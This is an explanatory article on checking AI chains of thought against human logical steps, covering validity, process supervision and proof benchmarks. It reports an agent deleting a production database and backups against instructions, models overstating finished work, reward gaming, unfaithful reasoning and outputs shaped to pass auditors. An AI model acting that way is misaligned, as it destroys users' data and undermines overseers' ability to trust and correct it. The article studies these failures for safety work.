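# Matching an AI system's reasoning steps to human logical steps as a safeguard against serious reasoning errors

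## What does it mean for an AI's reasoning to match human logical steps?

Some AI safety researchers propose that an artificial intelligence (AI) system should reason in steps that a person would recognise as logical. A person or a program could then read the reasoning, find a faulty step, and stop the system before anyone acts on the conclusion. The proposal applies mainly to language models, which write out much of their reasoning in ordinary words. "Match" and "logical" need careful definition because people use each word for several properties, and reasoning can have one of these properties without the others.

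### Language models and their written reasoning

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It produces its output one word or part of a word at a time, and each new piece depends on all the text so far, including what the model has already written. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. An agent is a language model with access to other software, so it can also run commands or change files.

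A chain of thought is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, compares it to a scratch pad on which the model leaves notes for itself. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that one pass through a model's network allows only a limited amount of sequential computation, however hard the problem. A model that writes down a partial result can use it on the next pass, so a harder problem can get more steps. Companies now sell "reasoning models" that routinely work this way. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives GPT-5 Thinking as an example.

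An overseer can read a model's reasoning notes because they are largely in human language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends more research into reading them, chiefly to catch a model's intent to misbehave. Matching human logical steps is meant to catch mistakes. A model with no bad intent can still draw a conclusion that its evidence does not support.

Here is a small case of that. A company lets an AI agent clear out computers it no longer needs. The agent works under the rule "You may delete a payment server only if it has a backup", and it has a register that lists S7 as a payment server with a backup. Its chain of thought runs:

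> S7 is a payment server.
> S7 has a backup.
> Therefore I may delete S7.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes the simplest way to count steps, which is to cut the text at the end of each sentence or at each blank line. Here that gives three steps. But the first two sentences only copy entries from the register, and the agent draws a conclusion only in the last. For checking, a step is one move from stated premises to a new claim, so the agent takes a single step, from the rule and the two register entries to the conclusion that deletion is permitted.

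Splitting a chain of thought at punctuation also produces steps of very uneven size, because its layout depends on the texts the model trained on. Some researchers have a second model do the splitting instead. People disagree about how small a step should be. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the sentence "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators marked as necessary to an explanation and another marked as unnecessary.

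### Validity, soundness and probable inference

A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid step can still have false premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example: every toaster is made of gold, anything made of gold is a time-travel device, and so every toaster is a time-travel device. All three statements are false, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. A sound argument has only valid steps and true premises, so its conclusion is always true.

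An argument can be bad even when its conclusion is true. The encyclopedia gives another example: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives there, and so he is a pope. All three claims were true during his papacy, but the same reasoning would imply that a Swiss Guard living at the Vatican is a pope. The encyclopedia shows that the argument's form is at fault by keeping it and changing the nouns: all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, therefore the Earth is a basketball.

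Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish conclusions that follow from form alone ("Tom is tall and thin, so Tom is tall") from conclusions that follow once the meanings of the words are fixed ("Tom is thin, so Tom is not overweight"). Both kinds are valid under the definition above, so validity does not always depend on form alone.

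Validity is a standard for deduction, in which the premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion. Much sensible reasoning is inductive instead. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* defines an inductive argument as one whose premises give some grounds for the conclusion. An example is "The last two hundred backups restored without trouble, so S7's backup will restore too." This argument is not valid, because S7's backup could be the bad one, but it isn't a blunder. It should be judged by how strongly the record supports the prediction, and whether that support is strong enough for what the company is about to do.

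Philosophers dispute how deep this division goes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* questions whether there is a clear line between the two at all. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that many inferences that seem to go beyond their premises become deductions once we state their background assumptions. If we add "S7's backup will behave like the last two hundred", the prediction follows strictly. The doubt remains, but it is now about the added premise, which someone has to check by observation.

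The definition of a step refers to *stated* premises because almost any bad argument would pass if a checker could add whatever assumption made each step valid.

### Where the agent's step goes wrong

The company's rule can be reworded slightly as "every payment server that the agent may delete has a backup." The argument is then that S7 has a backup, and therefore S7 is a server that the agent may delete. This has the same logical form as the argument about the popes.

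The mistake is to take a necessary condition for a sufficient one. A necessary condition must hold for something else to be true, while a sufficient condition guarantees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the example of a locked front door. Turning the key is necessary for opening the door without force, as in "I opened the door only if I used the key", but it isn't sufficient if the door is also bolted on the inside. "Only if" marks the necessary condition, so under S7 the agent needs a backup before it may delete, but other conditions may also have to be met.

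Let D stand for "the agent may delete S7" and B for "S7 has a backup". Applied to S7, the rule is D → B (if D, then B). The agent combines D → B with B and concludes D, a fallacy that logicians call affirming the consequent. If the register had shown no backup, the agent could have validly inferred not-D from D → B and not-B, and left the server alone.

A step is invalid if there is even one possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Suppose the company has a second rule, under which the finance department must release a payment server before anyone deletes it, and finance has not released S7. The deletion rule still holds and S7 has its backup, but the agent is not allowed to delete S7. If finance had released S7, the agent's conclusion might have been true, but it still would not have followed from the premises. A logic solver, a program that decides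 whether a formal conclusion follows from formal premises, can search for such situations automatically.

Most people who read those three lines quickly will let them pass, and one plausible explanation comes from *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*. In that paper, Cheng and Holyoak (1985) proposed that people seldom handle realistic situations with abstract rules of logic. Instead, they use sets of rules learned from ordinary life, each tied to a kind of situation. The set for permission includes "If the action is to be taken, then the precondition must be satisfied", which is the company's rule in general terms, and "If the precondition is satisfied, then the action may be taken", which is the agent's inference. On this theory, a rule about permission brings the whole set to mind, including the agent's inference, so the reader does not notice the gap.

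Cheng and Holyoak say that the second of these rules does not follow from the first. Their counterexample is a drinking law that requires drinkers to be over eighteen and free of recent drunk-driving violations. Under that law, being over eighteen would not be enough to permit someone to drink. They regard such rules as useful heuristics, which seems right for most everyday permissions, because somebody who mentions one precondition has usually mentioned the only one that matters. People also reason this way outside permissions, often affirming the consequent with abstract conditionals about letters and numbers on cards, as *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* notes.

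In ordinary English, too, people often take a conditional to mean "if and only if". Liu and Barthel (2021), in *Semantics Processing of Conditional Connectives*, describe how a listener who hears "If you mow the lawn, I will give you 5 dollars" tends to add that there will be no money without mowing, and so understands "if" as "if and only if". The linguists they discuss disagree about "only if". Laurence Horn's analysis of "only" starts from the observation that "Only Peter came" conveys that Peter came. Applied to conditionals, this analysis makes "only if P, Q" convey "if P, Q" as well. Elena Herburger objects that "Only if you work hard do you succeed" does not promise success to everyone who works hard.

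This matters for S7 because, if Horn's analysis fits the company's rule, the agent has understood the rule correctly and its step is valid. The example therefore needs the stipulation that the company means "only if" as logicians do, so that a backup is required and other requirements may exist. A real company would do well to state this before giving the rule to an agent.

### Four questions about one step

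Someone checking a step in the agent's reasoning could ask whether the step is valid, whether its premises are true, whether a person would reason this way, and whether this reasoning produced the answer. Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

The original example fails only on validity, because the company's rule is in force and S7 does have a backup. A competent engineer in a hurry could easily make the same inference, and we may suppose that the agent did reach its conclusion as it wrote. A reviewer who asks only whether the reasoning looks familiar will approve it. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call letting common judgement decide what follows from what "entailment by democracy". They accept it as a way to study how people use language, but not as a standard of correctness.

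If the rule were changed to "You may delete any payment server that has a backup", the agent's step would be valid, and as natural as before. But if the register were out of date and the backup of S7 no longer existed, the agent would reason correctly and still delete the server permanently. Checking each step against the text the agent received would not catch the error, because the agent copied the register correctly. Lee and Hockenmaier call agreement with the material given to the model *groundedness*, and a grounded step can still be false. To catch the error, someone would have to check whether the backup exists.

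A step can also be valid, start from true premises and contribute to the computation, yet be nothing like a step a person would take. Say the company has forty deletion rules with exceptions that refer to one another. An engineer would pick out the handful that concern S7 and go through them in turn. The agent turns all forty into one long expression in ones and zeros, simplifies it over several pages, and correctly finds that it may delete S7. A human-like step is of a kind and size that a competent person would take and could follow, and these pages contain hardly any. The steps can still be correct, but an engineer reading them would have little chance of noticing an error.

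In the last case, the more generous rule still applies and S7 has a good backup. The agent writes that any payment server with a backup may be deleted, that S7 is one, and that it may therefore delete S7. The written argument has no flaw, but the agent had settled on deletion because the request began "Please get rid of S7", and it would have reached the same answer about a server with no backup. Its written reasoning is not faithful, meaning that it does not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Reading the text cannot reveal this, because the fault lies in how the text relates to that computation. The UK AI Security Institute accordingly lists a model's chain of thought and its internal activations, the numbers that its network computes as it runs, as separate things to monitor. One can also alter a step that ought to matter, such as the line about the backup, and see whether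 the answer changes.

Researchers use "valid" and "faithful" in different ways. Nwadike and colleagues call a chain of thought valid when its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, which is a looser definition than the one used in logic. Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers use "faithful" both for text that is consistent with the question and the earlier steps, and for text that represents the model's internal process. The stated reasoning of the agent that was trying to please its user is faithful only in the first sense.

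### When a reasoning error is catastrophic

Most reasoning errors do little harm. If the agent wrongly deletes S7 and an engineer restores it from the backup within the hour, the company has lost an hour. For this safeguard, a reasoning error is catastrophic when someone or something acts on it, the stakes are high, the result is hard to reverse, and nobody notices in time to prevent the damage. Writers on AI risk often use the word for mass deaths or permanent loss of human control. Errors on that scale would meet this definition, but so would much smaller ones.

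An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, resembles the server example. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 erased the company's live database and all its backups, causing a thirty-hour outage and significant data loss. According to Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026), the agent had encountered mismatched login credentials during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, despite instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless asked.

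TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as the live data. The hosting company's interface let a single call wipe that volume without confirmation. Anyone who had reasoned that the data would survive a deletion because it had a backup would have been relying on a false premise. The company had to rebuild what it could by hand. The deletion took nine seconds, too short for a person to read a chain of thought and object, so any check on the agent's reasoning would have had to come before the command ran.

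## Why would matching human steps prevent serious errors?

Whoever checks an agent's reasoning before the agent acts needs steps they can judge, and several writers have argued for steps that a person can follow. The idea has no obvious founding paper. Some supporters worry about ordinary mistakes in long chains of reasoning, and others about AI systems that learn to cheat, so their arguments support somewhat different safeguards.

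### Small errors over a long chain

The simplest argument is that even a small error rate per step makes a mistake likely over a long chain of thought. Suppose each step is correct with probability p, independently of the other steps. A chain of n steps is then free of errors with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete only about 37% of its hundred-step chains without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To complete 90% of them without a mistake, it would have to average no more than about one mistake in 950 steps.

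A step checker is a person, model or program that judges whether a single step is acceptable. If it catches a fraction c of the faulty steps and the agent repairs them, the chance that a step is wrong falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). Catching half the faulty steps raises the 37% to 61%, and catching nine in ten raises it to 90%. This assumes that the checker never makes the agent abandon a correct step.

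Making the steps human-like affects the arithmetic only through c, and only when the checker is a person or something that judges as a person does. An engineer will catch almost nothing in pages of ones and zeros, but may catch a good deal in reasoning like a colleague's. A logic solver needs steps in a form it can process, whether or not a person would take them.

The formula also oversimplifies how language models reason. A model can correct a mistake twenty steps later. It can also make a false remark about the age of S7 that does no harm, because no rule mentions age. Mistakes also tend to cluster. Suppose a model misreads one problem in a hundred, gets every step of that problem wrong, and makes no other mistakes. It still gets 99% of its steps right, but now 99% of its chains are right too. Finally, n depends on how we count steps. Cutting every step in two doubles n, but each half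 should be easier to get right.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, offer a model in which later steps act on earlier errors. They treat the system's current belief as a point at some distance from the right answer, and write the error after step k as

eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how far the system shifts its belief at that step, α, between −1 and 1, is how well the question it just asked itself bears on the problem, and ε is random noise in its answer. If γ = 0.5 and there is no noise, well-aimed questions (α = 1) halve the error at every step, leaving an eighth of it after three steps. Misleading questions (α = −0.5) increase the error by a quarter at every step, nearly doubling it after three.

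Jin and colleagues derive from this that total error falls and then rises as the chain gets longer, so there is a best point to stop. The error rises only if later steps are larger or worse aimed than earlier ones. If α and γ stay constant and α is positive, the expected error levels off.

The researchers also asked eight language models to work out hidden rules from records of games. In one poker variant, a hand of five consecutive prime numbers beat three of a kind. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 thought for more than two and a half minutes and wrongly concluded that hands with more distinct ranks win. On one hidden chess rule, models without a reasoning stage, such as GPT-4o, scored 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. But the poker case shows a weakness in checking single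 steps. Once a model assumes that the number of distinct ranks decides the winner, each later step can be reasonable, so a checker would have to catch the early guess, which also looked reasonable.

### Rewarding the work instead of the result

If people can see a bad result and undo it, they can tolerate some bad reasoning steps. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), from the research organisation Ought, concerns the cases where they can't. It compares two ways of training AI systems: outcome supervision, which rewards only the final result, and process supervision, which rewards each reasoning step on its own merits.

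People already trust a lot of work because of how it was done. Stuhlmüller and Byun point out that astronomers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its makers had assembled it from well-understood modules, following a well-understood plan. Nobody had launched earlier versions to test it. Archaeologists likewise date the first stone tools by reasoning about the sediment that holds them, and have no record to check the answer against.

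To get an AI system to work like this, its designers have to break a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. Stuhlmüller and Byun's example is deciding whether to take iron supplements. You would first decide which kind of iron and which benefit you mean, and then search for papers. You would check whether each paper addresses your question, studies people like you, reports a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has a low enough risk of bias. You would discard every paper that fails a check and summarise the rest. If none remained, you would relax the question and search again. People can demonstrate each of these small tasks and mark a system's attempts at it, even though learning whether the supplements helped may take years.

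Stuhlmüller and Byun expect matching human steps to help with problems whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as predicting the long-term effects of a vaccine or a policy, and to protect against gaming. Suppose the server company trains its agent by rewarding every deletion that draws no complaint within a week. By the time a server has a backup, Finance has usually released it, so the inference "it has a backup, therefore I may delete it" nearly always earns the reward, and training strengthens it. A reviewer who checked the reasoning step could reject that inference the first time. The inference is only a bad habit, but the agent would be gaming the measure if it learned to prevent complaints by deleting the mailbox that receives them.

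Stuhlmüller and Byun think training AI systems on outcomes gets more dangerous as the systems become more capable. Developers cannot write down an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so they reward what looks good. If tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions ever becomes the easiest way to make things look good, a capable enough system trained this way will eventually do it.

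The milder form of this worry has some support. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. It reports this mostly on harder tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check, which is where we would expect it if Ought's argument is right. These are one user's impressions, though, and hard tasks would produce more unfinished work under any kind of training.

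Stuhlmüller and Byun call supervising the process "safety by construction". If people understand the role of every component, and have an argument that each component fills its role, then no part of the system should be searching for whatever scores well. They say only that this is a failure "we may be able to avoid". They concede that the components would themselves be neural networks, which always learn partly from outcomes. They also concede that training a whole system on its final result nearly always improves any single measure of performance, although the components soon lose any meaning of their own. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way have already replaced more structured ones. Stuhlmüller and Byun would settle for most systems being largely process-based, with a little training on outcomes, by the time AI transforms society.

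Another gap is that the list of steps may be incomplete. In the paper's own example, the iron procedure has no step for checking whether you already have too much iron, so you could carry out every step perfectly and still hurt yourself. The agent that wanted to delete S7 made the same kind of omission when it never asked about other requirements. A reviewer who judges each step on its merits also has to judge whether any steps are missing, which requires knowing the subject.

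### Mistakes that people know how to look for

Human-like reasoning might also help because people have long practice in guarding against human error. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, note that casinos rotate their dealers because people who do one task for too long start to make mistakes, and that surgical teams count their instruments so that none is left inside the patient. These measures work because we know roughly when and where other people go wrong. For example, someone who fails one calculus problem will probably fail the next, and will often admit to not knowing any calculus.

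According to Schneier and Sanders, language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and sound just as confident when they do. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. If they are right, a company that has watched an agent handle nineteen servers sensibly knows less about how it will handle the twentieth than it would know about an employee with the same record.

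Schneier and Sanders see two ways to respond. Developers could try to make models' mistakes more like human ones, for example by penalising a mistake more heavily in training when people find it hard to understand. Or they could design checks suited to machines, such as asking a model the same question many times in different words and combining the answers. Employees would not tolerate that check, but it can be used on a model whether or not its reasoning steps are human-like.

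The essay supports its contrast with examples, but qualifies it. Models, like people, respond to the wording of a question, favour familiar answers and lose track of the middle of a long document. The essay is also from January 2025, and several generations of models have been released since.

Even if models made the same kinds of mistakes as people, readers might not catch more of them. Most readers miss the mistake about S7 because they make the same inference themselves. Familiar mistakes are easier to prevent when there is a procedure against them, as hospitals have with surgical instruments. For S7, the procedure could be a form with a field for the approvals the deletion needs. Without a procedure, the reader and the agent may be prone to the same mistake, and human-like steps would then make it harder to see.

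### Unfamiliar situations

An AI system will meet cases unlike any it trained on, and will have to generalise from what it has learned. Alex Zhu argues about this with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts. Zhu expects that an AI honestly trying to do the right thing will by default make some disastrous mistake, because it doesn't understand what matters to us well enough to know when to ask.

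In the exchange, Zhu argues that an AI must represent the world as people do to generalise as they do, and that it must generalise this way to be safe on sufficiently general and open-ended tasks. Otherwise, a harmless sort of failure could turn into a catastrophe. Zhu is content for a program to do narrow tasks, such as playing Go, proving theorems or automating a large part of engineering, without thinking like a person. If people can break an open-ended task into narrow ones, the worry no longer applies to that task either, which puts Zhu close to Ought's position.

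The worry arises because people know much more than they can put into words. Zhu describes helping a very awkward friend who brings clever replies on slips of paper when he goes on dates, and reads from them when conversation stalls. Persuading the friend to stop carrying the slips is easy, but explaining what was wrong with them in a way that also rules out the next idea of that kind is much harder. Similarly, the company's engineers can forbid their agent to delete payment servers without approval, but they cannot list everything else an experienced colleague would hesitate to touch.

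Christiano agrees that people have a lot of implicit knowledge and that AI systems will probably generalise differently from humans. But he doesn't think an AI needs human representations to be safe, and he calls human-like generalisation neither the only strategy nor an especially promising one. He also expects subtle, well-meant errors with catastrophic results to be quite rare. Those he can imagine are things like accidentally starting a nuclear war, and it is hard to see how thinking like a person would prevent that.

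Christiano argues that an AI can mostly decide when to stop and ask by using simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources. Noticing that a binding agreement is a big decision takes very little sophistication, even though judging whether the agreement is a good one may take a great deal. This seems right about S7. An agent doesn't need to understand the payments business to work out that nobody can undo a deletion once the backup is gone.

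An agent can work out what it should do and still not do it. The PocketOS agent ran an irreversible command against its instructions. A storage system that requires a person to confirm every deletion therefore seems a better safeguard than the agent's judgement, because it works however the agent generalises.

Evidence on whether human-like representations help comes mostly from computer vision. Google DeepMind (2025) found that bringing vision models closer to human knowledge of how things group together made them more robust and better at generalising. This supports Zhu's view, although classifying images is very different from making a chain of deductions. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues instead that image models can be reliable enough for real use even though they classify in somewhat inhuman ways and are fooled by odd images that would fool no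 person. He is writing about an AI's motives, which he thinks could be quite alien in a system that still follows instructions safely. But he grants that people would find it harder to predict how a system with alien motives would behave in a new case, and the same is presumably true of alien reasoning.

### The thinking between the steps

Zhu also doubted that oversight could work if the overseer inspects only an agent's justifications. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, made a similar argument against process supervision. In his example, an AI has to find a cheaper design for lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks for a while and prints a first step, which is to list the existing technical approaches. Then it thinks again and prints a smaller step, and so on. Each printed line is the result of thinking that nobody saw, so an auditor who rewards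 the line is rewarding an outcome, even though the lines together look like a process that people can supervise.

Ought would reply that the unseen part should be kept small. Stuhlmüller and Byun want to limit both the computation that people cannot inspect and the information that a system can pass between steps in a form people cannot read. Byrnes accepts that an AI with very little room for hidden thought would be much less worrying, but he doubts that it could do much useful work.

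Most of Byrnes's analysis concerns a different version of process supervision, which he attributes to Holden Karnofsky. In this version, the AI may think for hours in private, cut off from the outside world, before it proposes an action. Auditors sometimes judge the proposal before anyone carries it out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to that one proposal. Byrnes agrees that this removes one danger, because the AI never earns a reward for a harmful real-world action that happened to work. However, the AI learns to make proposals that look better to auditors than they are. He considers this a much smaller problem than an AI that learns to seize power. It is still a serious problem for catching reasoning errors, because the training rewards steps for getting past the checker.

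Byrnes also expects the method to demand a lot of work from the auditor and to limit what the AI can do. Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier about the temperature at which the factory tempers its steel. This may be the right step, but the auditor would need to understand most of the project so far to know that, and to prefer it to a thousand similar-sounding proposals. An AI trained on the auditor's approval also has no reason to act on an insight that the auditor cannot follow. Byrnes suspects that such a system might achieve nothing of significance. However, he has in mind a future AI that learns by reinforcement in a more brain-like way, and he warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models.

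*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) supports a weaker form of the complaint. The paper discusses goals that look at most one step ahead. These often make an AI easier to correct but worse at its job, and the paper describes process supervision as recovering only part of the lost performance. Experiments are needed to measure how large the loss is for present-day language models.

### Resting safety on logic

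If an agent's own logic can keep it safe, its reasoning doesn't need to resemble human reasoning at all. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) propose basing safety on the agent's ability to reason, because that ability should grow as the agent improves, while values imposed by people may fade. They rely on an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which is roughly that anyone who acts for a purpose must value the freedom and well-being that acting requires, and must therefore claim a right to them. Gewirth concluded that such an agent would contradict itself by denying the same right to others who act for purposes.

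Other researchers have formalized a version of the argument so that a theorem prover, a program that constructs or checks formal proofs, can verify it. Kornai and colleagues propose joining such a prover to a system that learns from experience, and testing various combinations in a closed environment where the system can only prove theorems. They describe much of this as a research plan.

A verified proof establishes that Gewirth's conclusion follows from his premises as formalised. An AI could check every line without accepting the premises, or accept them but have no goal of avoiding self-contradiction. Kornai and colleagues discuss a form of this problem in terms of David Hume's dictum that reason is the slave of the passions. Their system would have one part that deduces and another that pursues learned goals, and they leave open which should be in charge.

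Valid reasoning can still be dangerous if the goal is bad. If the server agent has a rule that it must take every action that lowers the storage bill, and it observes that deleting S7 lowers the bill, it follows that it must delete S7. A logic solver will approve this step, and so will a human who looks only at the step, because the fault is in the rule.

False assumptions about the world do similar damage. Kornai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a short program to delete every file in one folder that also appears in a second folder. The program was correct and its comments explained it well. But if a user enters the same folder twice, the program deletes every file in that folder. If the "copy" in the second folder is only a pointer to the original, the program deletes the original and leaves the user with no copy of the file. They conclude that a safety check has to cover how a program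 behaves when conditions are not what its author expected, as well as whether the program is correct and easy to follow. PocketOS lost its backups in much the same way.

### What has to be true

A reader can stop the deletion of S7 only if the mistake appears in the text. If the mistake is a question about finance that the agent never asked, the reader has to know enough to notice that it is missing. The agent must also act on the written reasoning, so that correcting a step changes what it does. The reader then has to notice the mistake. Human-like steps make this easier if the reasoning was hard to follow, but harder if the mistake comes from a habit that people share. Finally, the reader has to find and correct the mistake before the command runs.

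The probabilities of meeting these conditions multiply. Suppose that 90% of faulty steps appear in the text, the checker notices 90% of those, and 90% of the resulting corrections arrive in time and take effect. The fraction c is then 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the chance that a hundred-step chain is free of errors rises from 37% to 76%. Nearly one chain in four would still contain a mistake, so for an irreversible action the company would still want a backup somewhere the agent cannot reach.

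Premises and goals need separate checks, because a well-formed step can contain a false premise or serve a bad goal. Someone has to verify that the backup exists and consider whether the company should want the rule. Any loss in performance also has to be small enough for developers to accept. If an AI does much worse when limited to steps people can follow, a company under pressure will be tempted to use one without that limit, quite possibly for the difficult work where an undetected error would do the most harm.

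## What reasoning errors do AI models make, and how often do right answers hide them?

Mathematics is a good place to look for reasoning errors behind right answers, because experts can usually agree on whether a proof works, even when they all accept its conclusion. For *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven evaluators check by hand five AI models' solutions to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The evaluators were former national olympiad medallists or people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in a relevant field.

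DeepSeek's R1 did best of the five models, but it solved only 3.8% of the problems correctly from start to finish. On problems that ask for a definite answer, such as a number, the models got between 31% and 63% of answers right, but the solutions behind those right answers were seldom fully correct. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer, its whole solution was correct in 12.5% of cases. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for the other three. These percentages may rest on very few solutions, since one in eight is 12.5% and two in fourteen is 14.3%. All five models are also long out of date.

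Mahdavi and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for every function f such that f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y) for all real numbers x and y. A model tries some simple forms, finds that f(x) = kx works, and gives that as the solution. The answer is right, but the model has shown only that functions of this form satisfy the equation, not the converse, that every function satisfying the equation has this form. The agent that was going to delete S7 also confused a statement with its converse. A proof takes a few more lines. The equation forces f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b), and working out f((x + 1)²) in two ways then gives f(x) = x·f(1).

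The evaluators found six kinds of fallacy in the failed solutions. Models generalised from a few examples, proposed methods without justifying them, and invented theorems. They also assumed what they had to prove, guessed by trial and error, and made serious miscalculations. Inventing theorems was the most common fallacy in four of the five models.

### What newer models get wrong

Later studies measure slightly different things. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) describes the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. Human graders judged 43% of the proofs correct. The results again showed that a model's success with final answers was a poor guide to the quality of its proofs.

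By early 2026, many of the remaining errors were harder to see. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models did almost perfectly in fields where a proof can follow a standard procedure, such as differential equations. In analysis, the theory behind calculus, they often averaged about 0.88 out of 1, but fewer of their proofs reached the pass mark of 0.9. Many scored around 0.75, which meant the proof had a sound structure and a plausible argument but a few subtle, fatal gaps.

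*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. An AI judge marked the proofs, and GPT-5.5, the strongest of the ten models tested, averaged 65.4% overall with four attempts at each problem. Wrong answers also lower that average, so we cannot tell from it how many right answers had faulty proofs.

Half of the problems in ComBench also require the model to produce an object, such as a colouring or a tiling, that a program can check. One asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. A full solution has to prove that fewer than 2112 tiles are not enough and show an arrangement that uses 2112. None of the ten models produced a full solution. When a proof scored well but the object failed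 the program's check, Zhang and colleagues often found that the AI judge had missed a gap in the proof, which merely asserted that a suitable object exists or described it too vaguely for anyone to build.

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models reason badly because they are unsure of the answer, by giving the correct answer to four fairly small models. In the first test, the models looked for three kinds of fault in written reasoning. Across the twelve comparisons, one for each model and kind of fault, having the answer made no significant difference in eleven and a negligible difference in the other. In the second test, the models wrote the reasoning themselves, and having the answer helped on one of four sets of questions, which tested everyday reading comprehension.

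Ling and colleagues conclude that the problem is how models put their reasoning together. They distinguish wrong steps from chains in which every step looks fine but some are missing or redundant. The fault-finding test is weak evidence about how models reason on their own, since spotting somebody else's mistake is a different task. But it suggests that knowing the right answer gives a reviewer little advantage in judging the steps.

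### ProofGrid

When a proof is written in ordinary language, its grade depends on the grader. Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoid this with ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which AI models write, check or complete proofs in very simple formal notation and a program marks the results. The problems use letters such as A and B in place of facts, so a model's knowledge of the world helps it little. For most of the proofs that models write, the program overlooks slips such as a missing bracket and reports the first serious error.

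The researchers tested 24 models, but only the strongest four to eight on the hardest sets. Writing short proofs has become one of the easier tasks: Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, got 94% of them right. On the other fourteen tasks, three of the strongest models scored as follows, in per cent.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check short proofs | 94 | 92 | 92 |
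| Check proofs of 720 to 987 lines | 48 | 64 | 65 |
| Restore hidden parts of short proofs | 98 | 90 | 89 |
| Restore hidden parts of long proofs | 34 | 32 | 6 |
| Fill gaps in short proofs | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Fill gaps in long proofs | 25 | 35 | 0 |
| Prove that a misbehaving circuit has a broken part | 94 | 87 | 14 |
| Write proofs for hard combinatorial problems | 72 | 53 | 44 |
| Check proofs for hard combinatorial problems | 96 | 84 | 93 |
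| Write proofs from three axiom patterns and one rule | 71 | 39 | 14 |
| The same, with larger problems | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Check and explain chains of equations | 93 | 75 | 71 |
| Name the equations behind every step | 79 | 94 | 70 |
| Fill gaps in chains of equations | 82 | 61 | 41 |

The companies have since released newer models, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. GPT-5.4 attempted only the three tasks with long proofs. It scored highest at restoring hidden parts (38%) and filling gaps (51%), but lowest at checking (44%). In the checking task, 41 of the 50 long proofs were correct, so a model that approved everything would have scored 82%.

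Length seems to cause much of the difficulty. The individual lines of the long proofs with hidden parts are, if anything, easier than those of the short ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found it fairly straightforward to make steady progress on several by hand. But a model has to keep hundreds of lines consistent, and it fails the whole problem if it gets one entry wrong.

In the task of naming equations, low error rates per step still left many proofs with at least one mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 justified 97% of individual steps correctly, but got every step right in only 70% of the proofs. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 98% and 79%. The proofs average about twenty steps, so if mistakes were independent, we would expect roughly 54% (0.97²⁰) and 67% (0.98²⁰) of proofs to be free of errors. The actual shares are higher because mistakes cluster in some of the proofs.

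Some of the combinatorial problems are hard because the conditions on the parts together imply a fact about the whole that is not obvious from any one condition. For example, each junction in a network might require either an odd or an even number of its links to be switched on. Adding up the switched-on links at all the junctions counts each link twice, so the total must be even. If an odd number of junctions require an odd count, no setting of the links can satisfy them all, although each junction's requirement is easy to meet on its own. The models did poorly on problems of this kind, and no model reached 40% on a similar family about counting.

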